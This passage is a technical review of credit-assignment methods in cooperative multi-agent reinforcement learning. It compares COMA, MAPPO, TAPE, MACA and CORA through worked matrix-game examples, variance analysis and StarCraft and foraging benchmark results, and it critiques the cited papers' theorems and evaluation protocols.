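Foerster and colleagues call this the counterfactual advantage. The table shows it next to the team advantage $Q(h,a)-V(h)$, which is the same for both agents. The values are for Lou and colleagues' game when both agents choose at random and the critic is exact.

| A's action, B's action | Team reward | Team advantage | COMA's signal for A | COMA's signal for B |
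|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0, a_0$ | 2 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| $a_0, a_1$ | −4 | −3.25 | −2 | −3 |
| $a_1, a_0$ | −1 | −0.25 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| $a_1, a_1$ | 0 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.5 |

When both take $a_0$, B gets twice as much credit as A because the team would have lost 6 if B had switched and 3 if A had switched.

The critic's design makes this practical. A critic with one output per joint action would need $20^{10}$ outputs for ten agents with 20 actions each. COMA's critic needs only 20, because it takes the teammates' actions as input and has one output for each action of a single agent. One pass through the network gives all the values in that agent's average, and a single batch covers the whole team. But the network has to generalize to a vast number of joint actions the team has never tried.

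### The self-consistency problem

COMA's advantage is aristocrat utility with the critic's estimate of team return in place of the reward. Wolpert and Tumer avoided this utility because of the self-consistency problem, which affects learners that store a running estimate of each action's value.

Suppose that, with the teammates' behavior fixed, an agent's three actions earn the team 10, 8 and 0. While the agent chooses at random, the average is 6, so the aristocrat utilities are 4, 2 and −6. The agent soon learns to take the first action almost every time. The average rises to nearly 10, and the running estimate for the first action falls towards 0. The agent has hardly tried the second action since, so the estimate for that action is still 2. Because the second action now has the higher estimate, the agent switches to it, even though the team earns less.

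COMA avoids the problem because its critic estimates the team's return, which stays 2 higher for the first action than for the second no matter how often the agent takes the first action.

### What COMA optimizes

Foerster and colleagues' convergence lemma starts from the fact that the baseline adds nothing to the expected gradient. The agents' expected updates therefore add up to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, Q(h,a)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid h)\, Q(h,a)\big],$$

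where $\theta$ holds the parameters of all the policies and $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the product of the agents' action probabilities. As Peshkin and colleagues had shown, this is also the gradient for one learner that controls the whole team. An existing theorem about single-agent actor-critic then gives the result: with probability 1, the gradient of the team's expected return comes arbitrarily close to zero as training goes on. Foerster and colleagues describe this as convergence to a locally optimal policy.

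The theorem requires a policy that changes smoothly with its parameters, a critic that learns faster than the policy, and a critic whose mathematical form matches the policy's. The neural networks in the experiments do not guarantee these conditions. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, adds that COMA's critic receives the true state of the world when it should receive the agents' histories. In a standard test problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and agents can open a door or listen for faint clues. A critic that receives only the state has one value for "tiger on the left" and one for "tiger on the right". Neither value rises after the team hears the tiger ten times on the same side, although the team is then better off, so the critic assigns no value to listening. A critic that receives both histories and state avoids this error.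 According to Amato, state-only critics can still work well in nearly fully observable tasks, such as the later StarCraft benchmark.

COMA therefore gives individual credit while training on the team's value. Each agent's signal is its own aristocrat utility, and with an exact critic the expected gradient is the gradient of the team's return. DOP uses the same signal, up to a baseline, but computes it from a critic restricted to a weighted sum. The usual contrast between DOP as individual credit and COMA as team training is a difference between their critics.

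### COMA's record on StarCraft

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on four StarCraft battles between equal sides. They ran each method 35 times and measured its win rate over 200 battles after every 100 training episodes. They compared COMA with independent actor-critic (IAC) and with two variants of COMA that also had centralized critics. Central-V learned only the team's value $V$ and used the temporal-difference error. Central-QV learned both $Q$ and $V$ and used $Q - V$, which differs from COMA in the baseline. The table gives average win percentages at the end of training.

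| Battle | Hand-written strategy | IAC-V | IAC-Q | Central-V | Central-QV | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 47 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 18 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 19 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

COMA had the highest average of the learning methods in every battle, although it scored below the hand-written strategy in the last one. Most of its lead over independent learning appeared when the critic was centralized. Central-QV beat IAC-Q by 13 to 27 points, and replacing the team's baseline with the counterfactual one added another 4 to 10. The 95 percent confidence intervals of COMA and central-QV overlap in three of the four battles. The gap between central-QV and IAC-Q may also have another cause, because the individual critics shared most of their network with the policy, while the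 centralized critics had separate networks.

COMA did much worse in later tests. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan and colleagues (2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark of 14 battles in StarCraft II. Three value-based methods, including one in which each agent learned independently, clearly outperformed COMA. COMA did poorly in four of the five easiest battles. Samvelyan and colleagues attributed the gap to the value-based methods' more efficient use of data, since those methods can reuse old episodes.

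A shortage of samples can't fully explain COMA's poor results. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2020) compared nine methods on 25 tasks and allowed those that need fresh data ten times as many samples. COMA was still among the worst in most tasks and was competitive in only one StarCraft battle. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, its return was 1.2, compared with 26.3 for independent actor-critic, the approach it was meant to improve on. Papoudakis and colleagues found that COMA's counterfactual advantage had very high variance.

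### One advantage for the whole team

The best method in that warehouse, with a return of 49.4, was multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), which makes no attempt to separate the agents' contributions. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used single-agent method that limits how far each batch of experience can move the policy. In the multi-agent version, agent $i$ maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i \mid h_i)}.$$

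The ratio $\rho_i$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. If the advantage $A$ is positive, raising the ratio above $1+\epsilon$ brings no further gain, and if $A$ is negative, neither does lowering it below $1-\epsilon$.

In the basic version, $A$ is the team advantage, estimated from the rewards that followed and a centralized estimate of $V$, and it is the same for every agent. After a good step, the update therefore reinforces a useless action as much as the one that won the battle. The difference between them emerges only over many steps, because the useless action comes before good and bad results about as often as the agent's other actions do, so its reinforcement averages out.

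Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, found that training every agent on the team's value works well with little tuning. Across 23 StarCraft battles, the better version of their method, MAPPO, had median win rates of 84 to 100 percent. QMIX, a leading value-based method, matched it on many battles but won only 9 percent in one of the hardest, where MAPPO won 88 percent. In six football exercises, MAPPO succeeded in 66 to 95 percent of attempts and QMIX in 3 to 16 percent. Every football player received the sum of all the players' individual rewards, so each one learned from how its actions affected the others' rewards as well as its own.

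These results also weaken the case against individual critics. Yu and colleagues found that independent PPO, whose critic takes only the agent's own observations as input, did about as well as MAPPO on most StarCraft battles. MAPPO's centralized critic made more difference in five-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. MAPPO averaged 23.0 there, compared with 20.8 for independent PPO. With two players, the averages were 23.9 for MAPPO and 24.0 for independent PPO.

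By the end of 2024, Amato described MAPPO as very popular and COMA as very influential but no longer widely used, because newer methods tend to outperform it. MAPPO remains a standard baseline, though it is no longer the strongest method on every benchmark. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Xie, 2025) compares several methods in the same PPO framework that, with few exceptions, differ only in how they compute the advantage. Across 11 battles from SMAC and its more random successor SMACv2, MAPPO's win rate ranged from 40 to 99.5 percent and COMA's from 0 to 7 percent.

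Zhao and Xie's method, MACA, outperformed MAPPO on all six SMACv2 battles, with win rates of 63 to 79 percent compared with MAPPO's 40 to 57. Its baseline is a weighted average of three others. One averages over the agent's own action, as in COMA, one over everyone's actions, as in MAPPO, and one over the actions of the agent and the teammates most closely related to it. All three average out the agent's own action, so the mixture is still a baseline. Individual credit can evidently help even where it fails as the only signal. In the two battles where Zhao and Xie tested the baselines separately, the COMA baseline alone won less than 1 percent of the time, but removing it from the mixture lowered the win rate from 87 to 78 percent in one battle and from 76 to 62 in the other.

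### How teammates add noise to the gradient

COMA's baseline and the team's baseline leave the expected gradient the same if the critic is exact. The gap between COMA and MAPPO must therefore come mainly from noise or from errors in the critic. Kuba and colleagues analyze the noise by splitting the variance of agent $i$'s sampled update, $g_i$, into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[g_i] = \mathrm{Var}_h\big[\mathbb{E}[g_i \mid h]\big] + \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a_{-i}}\big[\mathbb{E}_{a_i}[g_i]\big]\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{h,a_{-i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{a_i}[g_i]\big].$$

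The variance in an agent's gradient estimate comes from differences between situations, the teammates' actions, and the agent's own action. A baseline affects only the variance from the agent's own action, because it does not change the estimate's average over those actions in any given situation.

This example uses Lou and colleagues' game. The parameter is the probability that A takes $a_1$, and both agents choose at random. With exact critics, all four signals below give an average update of 0.5, but their variances are very different. The first part is zero because there is only one situation.

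| Signal for A | Variance from A's action | Variance from B's action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team value $Q(h,a)$ | 8.5 | 12.25 | 20.75 |
| Team advantage | 6.25 | 12.25 | 18.5 |
| COMA's advantage | 0 | 12.25 | 12.25 |
| Individual critic, less its average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

COMA removes all the noise that a baseline can remove here. The remaining 12.25 arises because B's action changes which of A's actions is better. An individual critic avoids this noise too, because it averages over B's actions before the update.

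Teammates can also make the own-action part larger. In the coin game with 100 agents, the other 99 change the total without changing what the agent's own choice is worth. Their effect on the total still multiplies the agent's update, whichever way its own coin falls. If the parameter is again a probability, the update from the team advantage averages 2 with a variance of 396 (a standard deviation of about 20), while COMA's update is always exactly 2.

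Kuba and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Without a baseline, the variance of the update from a centralized critic exceeds that from an individual critic by at most

$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $\epsilon$ is the largest counterfactual advantage any agent can have, and $B_i$ is the largest size of $\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i$. The bound grows in proportion to the number of teammates, and the coin game reaches it exactly. For COMA, the corresponding bound is $(\epsilon_i B_i)^2/(1-\gamma^2)$, where $\epsilon_i$ is the largest counterfactual advantage of agent $i$ alone. It has no factor for team size, but it can still be large if a single agent is able to undo its teammates' mistakes.

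COMA's baseline is also not quite the best one. Aristocrat utility minimizes the variance of the signal, but the update multiplies the signal by $\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i$, which is largest for rare actions. The best baseline gives those actions more weight:

$$b^*(h,a_{-i}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\big[Q(h,a)\,\|\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\big[\|\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i\|^2\big]}.$$

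In Kuba and colleagues' example, an agent chooses among three actions worth 2, 1 and 100, with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. COMA subtracts a baseline of 11.7 from these values. A version of the best baseline that needs less computation, which uses the gradient at the network's last layer, is about 43.7. Using it instead of COMA's baseline lowers the variance from 1,015 to 673. In their experiments, this baseline made training more stable and improved both COMA and MAPPO.

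### Checking learned credit against replays

In theory, COMA should do better than methods with a shared advantage, such as MAPPO, when teammates add a lot of noise, but MAPPO performs better in practice. One possible reason Zhao and Xie mention is action shadowing, in which a good joint action looks bad to each agent because its teammates do not yet play their part often enough. But action shadowing comes from averaging over teammates' actions. Baselines do not change that average, so action shadowing should hold back MAPPO as much as COMA.

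Errors in the critic are a more likely cause, because the two methods use their critics differently. MAPPO's critic estimates only $V$, and much of the evidence that one action is better than another comes from rewards the team collected. An error in the current value estimate only makes the baseline worse, although errors in later values can still bias the update. COMA's advantage is a difference between its critic's estimates, so any error in that difference goes directly into the update.

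The differences in value between an agent's actions can be small compared with the values themselves. Suppose returns vary with a standard deviation of 10, and an agent's choice changes the return by 0.1. A critic that explains 95 percent of the variation in returns has a typical error of about 2.2. Unless that error is nearly the same for all of the agent's actions, it will obscure the 0.1 difference.

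Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, tested this directly. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire that spreads randomly over a grid, and each has 20 possible actions per step. The simulator can return to any moment and replay it with a different action but the same random events. To check four trained COMA-style critics, Moghaddasi replayed each of an agent's 20 actions to the end of the fire 16 times. The critics explained 91 to 95 percent of the variation in team return, but their credit estimates were 9 to 16 times too large. At earlier moments, with 64 replays per action for a less noisy measurement, the estimates were 20 to 42 times too large.

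The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, and so did untrained critics of the same design. One likely reason is that the critic learns only from the action an agent took at each moment. It has to infer the values of the other 19 actions from other moments, and it can get them wrong even if it fits the returns it was trained on.

An error of scale alone might do no harm, because PPO rescales the signal in every batch. It matters more that the critics rank the actions correctly, and the replays were too noisy to show whether they did, even with 256 replays per action for one critic. Most of the moments in the main test also came late in a fire, when the agents had less left to influence.

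The four critics came from a larger experiment in which Moghaddasi trained agents with different signals in the same PPO framework, using eight random seeds for each signal. The burn score measures how long the land burned, so lower is better.

| Signal | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 26.6% |
| Reward for treating cells on or beside the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward computed by replay | 20.9% |
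| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat every other signal on all eight seeds, while the learned credit did no better than the shared reward. Half of the agents trained on learned credit had stopped learning because their action scores had moved beyond a limit set in the program. Removing the limit did not help. Learned credit then scored 27.3 percent, compared with 26.6 percent for the shared reward.

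Accurate individual credit can therefore help a great deal in this task, but reduced noise may not be the only reason. The replay removes an agent's work for one step at a time, starting from a fire that the agent's earlier actions have already changed. The subtracted term is thus a baseline for the current action but not for earlier ones, so the agents do not exactly follow the gradient of the team's return. For example, a crew that digs a firebreak gets no credit for the spread it blocks in later steps. In a fire that Moghaddasi had chosen in advance, ground crews trained this way mostly attacked the flames directly with water.

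## The case for sharing utilities within random coalitions

Each agent in DOP learns from its own term alone, while all agents in MAPPO share one advantage. A method between these two could let an agent learn from some of its teammates' terms. Lou and colleagues argue for this middle position because they think a centralized critic causes centralized-decentralized mismatch and individual utilities limit cooperation.

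Topology-based multi-agent policy gradient (TAPE) gives each agent a coalition utility, the sum of its own aristocrat utility and those of the teammates it is linked to. TAPE draws new random links for every policy update.

### One calculation against each extreme

Lou and colleagues support both complaints with their two-agent game. The team earns 2 if both agents take $a_0$, 0 if both take $a_1$, −4 if only A takes $a_0$, and −1 if only B does.

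Suppose A has nearly learned the best policy and takes $a_1$ only with a small probability $\epsilon$. A takes $a_0$, but B takes $a_1$. COMA's signal for A is the reward minus its average over A's own actions:

$$-4 - \big[(1-\epsilon)(-4) + \epsilon \cdot 0\big] = -4\epsilon.$$

The signal is negative, so the update makes $a_0$ less likely, and B's mistake has pushed A away from a good policy. Lou and colleagues expect other centralized critics to cause similar problems. However, this signal comes from a single joint action. If B also takes $a_0$, the same formula gives A a signal of $3\epsilon$. On average, the updates push A away from $a_0$ only if B takes $a_1$ more than 3/7 of the time.

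In the calculation against individual critics, both agents start by choosing actions at random. A's critic then values $a_0$ at −1 and $a_1$ at −0.5, while B's critic values $a_0$ at 0.5 and $a_1$ at −2. If each agent switches to the action its critic values more, A takes $a_1$, B takes $a_0$, and the team earns −1.

That is one greedy step, whereas policy gradient changes the probabilities gradually. B's preference for $a_0$ is five times as strong as A's preference for $a_1$, so B changes faster. With exact critics and small steps, A's probability of taking $a_0$ falls by less than one percentage point before B takes $a_0$ often enough to make it A's better action too. The team then settles on the outcome worth 2. The example therefore shows that individual critics can mislead agents that change their behavior abruptly, but doesn't show the same for agents that follow the gradient.

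### Who counts whose utility

TAPE records the links in a matrix $E$ with one row and one column per agent. The entry $E_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ counts agent $j$'s utility in its own update, and 0 otherwise. Every agent counts its own utility, so $E_{ii}$ is always 1. Links can be one-way, so agent A may count B's utility while B ignores A's. The links affect only training, and agents do not communicate through them when they act.

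The coalition utility of agent $i$ is

$$U_i^{co} = \sum_j E_{ij}\, U_j,$$

where $U_j$ is agent $j$'s aristocrat utility. DOP is the case with no links between agents. Lou and colleagues put COMA and other methods with centralized critics at the opposite end, with every possible link, because a mistake by one agent can reach all the others through the critic.

This description fits COMA's critic but not its signal. With every link present, the formula gives each agent the sum of all agents' aristocrat utilities, while COMA gives each agent only its own. When the critic is a weighted sum, as in TAPE, these utilities add up to the team advantage. Adding every link to DOP therefore gives all agents the same advantage, as in MAPPO, and does not produce COMA.

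### The stochastic version

TAPE has one version built on DOP and another built on PAC, a 2022 method with a different kind of policy update. The DOP version, called stochastic TAPE, keeps DOP's critic and changes only the policy update, which becomes

$$g_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \sum_j E_{ij}\, k_j(h)\, Q_j(h,a_j)\Big].$$

In each training round, the agents play some episodes, and the critic learns from these and from stored older ones. TAPE then draws a new set of links and updates the policies using only the new episodes.

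The table shows the effect of a link in the two-agent game. Both agents choose at random, and the critic is the best-fitting weighted sum.

| A's action, B's action | A's own utility | B's own utility | A's signal if linked to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0, a_0$ | −0.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| $a_0, a_1$ | −0.25 | −1.25 | −1.50 |
| $a_1, a_0$ | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| $a_1, a_1$ | 0.25 | −1.25 | −1.00 |

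After an episode in which both agents took $a_0$ and earned 2, A becomes less likely to take $a_0$ without the link and more likely to take it with the link. Lou and colleagues see this increase as cooperation, because the link rewards A when B does well. B's term does not depend on what A does, so the average signal for $a_0$ is still −0.25, but the link makes the signal vary much more.

### The deterministic version

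Deterministic TAPE is for methods in which the policy outputs an action directly instead of a set of probabilities. The learner computes how a small change in the action would change the critic's value, and adjusts the policy to raise that value. In PAC, each agent has its own value $Q_i$, and a neural network $f$, called the mixing network, combines these values into a team value. The network can be nonlinear, but raising an agent's value never lowers the team value.

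When TAPE updates agent $i$, it replaces the values of unlinked teammates with zeros before they enter the mixing network:

$$Q^{i}_{co}(s,a) = f\big(s,\; E_{i1}Q_1,\; \dots,\; E_{in}Q_n\big),$$

where $s$ is the state of the world. The aim is to stop an unlinked teammate's bad action from lowering the value that guides agent $i$.

Only $Q_i$ depends on agent $i$'s action, so the chain rule splits the slope of the team value into two factors:

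$$\nabla_{a_i} Q^{i}_{co} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial Q_i}\,\nabla_{a_i} Q_i.$$

The zeros affect only the first factor, which is never negative, so in any one situation they change how far agent $i$ moves but not in which direction. If $f$ were a weighted sum, the first factor would be agent $i$'s weight and the zeros would change nothing.

PAC also gives each agent's critic extra information about what seems to be the best joint action, and it rewards policies for staying somewhat random. Deterministic TAPE keeps both features.

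### Why the links are random

Lou and colleagues wanted agents to try many patterns of cooperation, so they compared three standard ways of generating random networks. The Barabási–Albert model produces a few highly connected hubs. The Watts–Strogatz model produces "small worlds", in which a short chain of links connects any two members. In the Erdős–Rényi model, each possible link is present with probability $p$, independently of the others.

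Lou and colleagues generated 1,000 networks for 12 agents with each of the three models. For each network, they measured the average number of links per agent and the smallest number of links whose removal would split the network in two. The Erdős–Rényi networks varied the most, ranging from no links to all of them. Stochastic TAPE performed best with this model on MMM2, a hard StarCraft map, and the other two models also ranked in the same order on performance as on variety. With every link present, results differed greatly between runs, which Lou and colleagues attribute to mistakes spreading through the team.

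A single value of $p$ cannot have produced the variety in that comparison. With 12 agents and $p = 0.3$, nearly all networks have an average of two to five links per agent, and a network with no links practically never occurs. But TAPE uses one fixed $p$ in training, so the agents see many different coalitions, most of similar size. In a team of ten with $p = 0.3$, an agent is linked to 2.7 teammates on average.

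### What the theorems establish

Like DOP, stochastic TAPE has a policy improvement theorem, and the proof extends the one for DOP by a single step. It shows that the change in the probability of action $a_i$ is proportional to

$$d\,k_i(h)\,Q_i(h,a_i) + C,$$

where $d$ is a weight for how often the situation and the teammates' actions occur, and $C$ contains the terms of the linked teammates. Because $C$ is the same for all of agent $i$'s actions, actions with higher $Q_i$ still receive larger changes, and the rest of DOP's proof applies. It needs the same idealized conditions. The theorem holds for any set of links, including none, so it gives no reason to prefer TAPE to DOP.

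The argument that TAPE improves cooperation rests on a second theorem, about the variance of the updates. Lou and colleagues adopt a rule of thumb that a learner explores more possibilities if its updates are more varied. They prove that

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\text{TAPE update}\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big[\text{DOP update}\big] + p^2 \sum_{j \ne i} \mathrm{Var}[C_j],$$

where $C_j = d\,k_j Q_j$ is the contribution of teammate $j$. The extra variance grows with the square of $p$, and they conclude that TAPE is better at finding ways to cooperate.

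Their proof averages the update over all possible sets of links before it takes the variance, while TAPE actually draws one set for each update. A link that is present with probability $p$ then adds

$$p\,\mathrm{Var}[C_j] + p(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C_j]\big)^2.$$

For small $p$, this is roughly proportional to $p$, not $p^2$. At $p = 0.1$, the actual increase is at least ten times what the theorem states.

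It is less clear that the extra variance helps. Wang and colleagues designed DOP to remove this variance. Lou and colleagues accept that more links also bring more mismatch, so they use $p$ to balance exploration against interference. Neither theorem gives the best balance, so it has to be found by experiment.

### Three harder matrix games

Lou and colleagues designed three one-step games to test whether ignoring teammates harms cooperation. Each game has two agents with three actions each. Where rewards differ between the games, the table lists them in the order Easy, Medium, Hard.

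| | Teammate takes $a_0$ | Teammate takes $a_1$ | Teammate takes $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes $a_0$** | 4 | −8 / −16 / −16 | −8 / −16 / −16 |
| **Agent takes $a_1$** | −1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 |
| **Agent takes $a_2$** | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The best outcome is for both to take $a_0$, but the agent that chooses the row risks a large penalty. If its teammate chooses at random, $a_0$ earns −4 on average in the Easy game and −9.3 in the other two, while $a_1$ and $a_2$ earn close to 0. $a_0$ becomes the agent's best action only when the teammate takes it more than 62 percent of the time in the Easy game and more than 76 percent in the Medium game. The Hard game adds a second stable outcome, in which both agents take $a_1$ and earn 1.

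Lou and colleagues trained stochastic TAPE, DOP, COMA and the value-based method QMIX for 10,000 rounds with four random seeds. They set $p$ to 0.7, so each agent counted its teammate's utility in most updates. They turned off learning from old episodes in TAPE and DOP so that the two differed only in the links.

TAPE outperformed the other methods by a wide margin and learned to reach the best outcome even in the Hard game. DOP coordinated badly and learned much more slowly, although its agents sometimes found the large reward by chance. QMIX also did poorly. Its mixing network assumes that an agent's best action does not depend on what its teammates do, which is false in these games.

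COMA did much better than DOP. Lou and colleagues say this is because COMA's agents maximize the team's value, while DOP's agents maximize individual utilities. But their critics also differ. COMA's critic can learn the value of each joint action because these games have only nine, while DOP's critic uses a weighted sum that cannot represent these values accurately.

The order was reversed on StarCraft, where COMA won no battles on any of the six maps that Lou and colleagues used, and they left it out of their plots. StarCraft has too many joint actions for a critic to learn about each one separately. The critic's accuracy could explain COMA's success in the matrix games and its failure on StarCraft at least as well as the agents' objectives could.

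The comparison between TAPE and DOP is cleaner because both use the same kind of critic. It shows that adding a teammate's term can help in a game with heavy penalties, but not whether the benefit came from accounting for the teammate's utility or from more varied updates.

### Foraging and StarCraft

In level-based foraging, agents move around a grid and collect scattered food. Each agent and each item has a level, and the agents beside an item can collect it only if their levels together are high enough. The team gets a reward only when it collects something, and its return is 1 if it collects everything. Lou and colleagues set $p$ to 0.3 and compared TAPE with DOP, PAC, QMIX and two other methods.

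On an 8×8 grid, two agents had 25 steps to collect three food items, each of which required both agents. Stochastic TAPE learned fastest and reached the highest return. On a 15×15 grid with four agents, five items and 120 steps, only PAC and deterministic TAPE learned to collect food, and deterministic TAPE did better.

Simpler methods can also learn a foraging task with the same grid size and the same numbers of agents and items. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, independent actor-critic reached a return of 0.93 and a version with a centralized critic reached 0.95, while QMIX reached 0.25 and COMA 0.12. The actor-critic methods had 20 million steps of experience, four times as much as Lou and colleagues allowed. Lou and colleagues' results may therefore show that the other methods learn this task slowly, not that they cannot learn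 it.

Lou and colleagues tested mainly on six StarCraft maps, three rated hard and three very hard. They ran each method four times for 5 million steps, measured its win rate over 32 test battles every 20,000 steps, and reported the median across runs. Both versions of TAPE outperformed the methods they were built on, and deterministic TAPE did best overall. Its lead over PAC was clearest on one of the hardest maps, where six hydralisks face eight zealots.

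Stochastic TAPE had its most striking result on a map where two colossi face 64 zerglings. DOP did badly there, but stochastic TAPE beat every method except deterministic TAPE. Lou and colleagues set $p$ to 0.1, so in 81 percent of the updates neither of the two agents was linked to the other, and TAPE's update had the same form as DOP's. Either an occasional shared update makes a great difference, or the two methods' runs differed for some other reason.

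Lou and colleagues also compared TAPE with InfoPG, which does not use centralized training and has each agent's policy take its neighbors' policies into account. Both versions of TAPE earned much higher returns than InfoPG on all six maps.

### Varying the number of links

If TAPE works by balancing cooperation against mismatch, an intermediate number of links should work best. Lou and colleagues tested this on MMM2, where each side has ten or more units of several types. They trained stochastic TAPE with values of $p$ from 0 to 0.9 and deterministic TAPE with values from 0.05 to 1, and compared the win rates with those of DOP and PAC. They measured stochastic TAPE at the end of training, but measured deterministic TAPE halfway through to see how fast it learned. In both cases, performance rose with $p$ and then fell.

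This is the most direct evidence for a compromise, but it does not show what the agents are balancing. Performance would also rise and then fall if a little extra randomness helped exploration and too much obscured the signal, even if concern for teammates had no effect.

They also selected links during training. At each step, they drew several random sets of links for an agent, made a separate update with each, and kept the updated policy that the critic rated highest with the teammates' policies unchanged. After more than a million draws, they counted how often each link appeared in the chosen sets. Links appeared more often than expected by chance when $p$ was 0.01, and less often when $p$ was 0.3. Lou and colleagues conclude that adding links helps when there are few, and removing them helps when there are many.

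The frequencies shifted by at most about 0.04. The search also scored each set by the critic's estimate after a single update rather than by battles won, and the two measures may disagree. With ten agents, the size of the team on MMM2, the search favored fewer links at $p = 0.3$, yet Lou and colleagues used this value for stochastic TAPE on that map.

They chose $p$ separately for each StarCraft map, using either 0.1 or 0.3 for stochastic TAPE and either 0.5 or 0.7 for deterministic TAPE. Each version thus stayed closer to the method it was built on, since DOP has no links and PAC has all of them. A link means something different in each version, so there is no reason to expect the same $p$ to be best for both, and the results do not show a single ideal amount of sharing.

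### What four runs and these baselines can show

Four runs per method is a small sample in a field where results vary so much. Even if two methods are equally good, all four runs of one will beat all four runs of the other in about one in 35 comparisons. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues reviewed 75 papers in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) and recommended ten runs with 95 percent confidence intervals. They found that reported results for QMIX on MMM2 differed between papers even when the game version, training time and all other stated details were the same.

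The choice of maps also affects the results. Gorsane and colleagues reanalyzed the original StarCraft benchmark data, in which QMIX beat the simpler method VDN across 14 maps. When they kept only six maps, two from each level of difficulty, the performance difference disappeared and VDN learned faster.

Lou and colleagues chose $p$ for each map but kept DOP and PAC at their recommended settings, which gave TAPE a further advantage. If TAPE and DOP were equally good, TAPE would have about a 1 in 64 chance of beating DOP on all six maps. That chance would rise to about 1 in 11 if Lou and colleagues picked the better of two values of $p$ from the same runs they reported. But TAPE improved on both DOP and PAC, and did so in foraging too, so luck is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

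Small programming choices can also decide a comparison. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) describes an experiment with simple learners on a grid in which a default tie-breaking rule determined which method won. Lou and colleagues built TAPE on the existing code for DOP and PAC, which reduces this risk in comparisons with those two methods but not with the other baselines, which they ran with recommended settings.

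Those settings can make a baseline look much weaker than it is. In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), tuning QMIX separately for each map raised its best win rate from 0 to 100 percent on the corridor map and from 0 to 93 percent on the six-hydralisk map. Lou and colleagues also left out MAPPO and independent PPO, although Yu and colleagues had already tested both on all six maps. The table gives the values of $p$ in TAPE and the win percentages of these other methods.

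| Map | $p$, stochastic TAPE | $p$, deterministic TAPE | Tuned QMIX | MAPPO | Independent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 0.3 | 0.5 | – | 100 | 99 |
| 5 marines against 6 marines | 0.1 | 0.7 | 90 | 89 | 88 |
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 0.1 | 0.7 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Corridor | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| MMM2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 91 | 87 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 0.1 | 0.5 | 93 | 88 | 84 |

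The PPO results come from six runs of up to 10 million steps, twice TAPE's training, so they do not show that PPO would beat TAPE on equal terms. But they weaken the claim that both extremes fail. MAPPO corresponds to having every link, and Lou and colleagues class independent learners such as independent PPO as having none. MAPPO and independent PPO both win most battles on all six maps. The experiments therefore support only the narrower conclusion that random links improved two particular methods.

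### Coalitions with values of their own

TAPE adds up individual utilities, so it cannot recognize a group of agents whose actions are valuable only in combination. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core*, instead estimate what each coalition's actions are worth together. Their method, CORA, defines the advantage of a coalition $C$ as

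$$A_C = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-C}}\big[Q(h, a_C, a_{-C})\big] - V(h).$$

This is the team's expected return if the members of $C$ repeat the actions they just took and everyone else follows their usual policies, minus the team's usual return.

CORA then divides the team advantage among the agents. The shares must add up to the team advantage, and the members of each coalition must together receive at least $A_C - \epsilon$. CORA allows the shortfall $\epsilon$ because the shares often cannot give every coalition its full $A_C$, but it keeps $\epsilon$ as small as possible. CORA also penalizes very unequal shares.

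In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, agent 1's action has an advantage of 5 when agent 2 behaves as usual, and agent 2's action has an advantage of −5 when agent 1 behaves as usual. Together, the two actions have an advantage of −5, so a shared signal would discourage both. CORA gives agent 1 a share of 2.5 and agent 2 a share of −7.5, so only agent 2's action becomes less likely.

A team of ten has 1,023 possible coalitions, so CORA evaluates a random sample of them to save computation. A larger sample would come closer to the intended division of credit. In TAPE, by contrast, the random links are meant to help by exposing agents to different patterns of cooperation. Ji and colleagues report that CORA outperformed the methods they compared it with in matrix games, StarCraft, simulated football and robot control.

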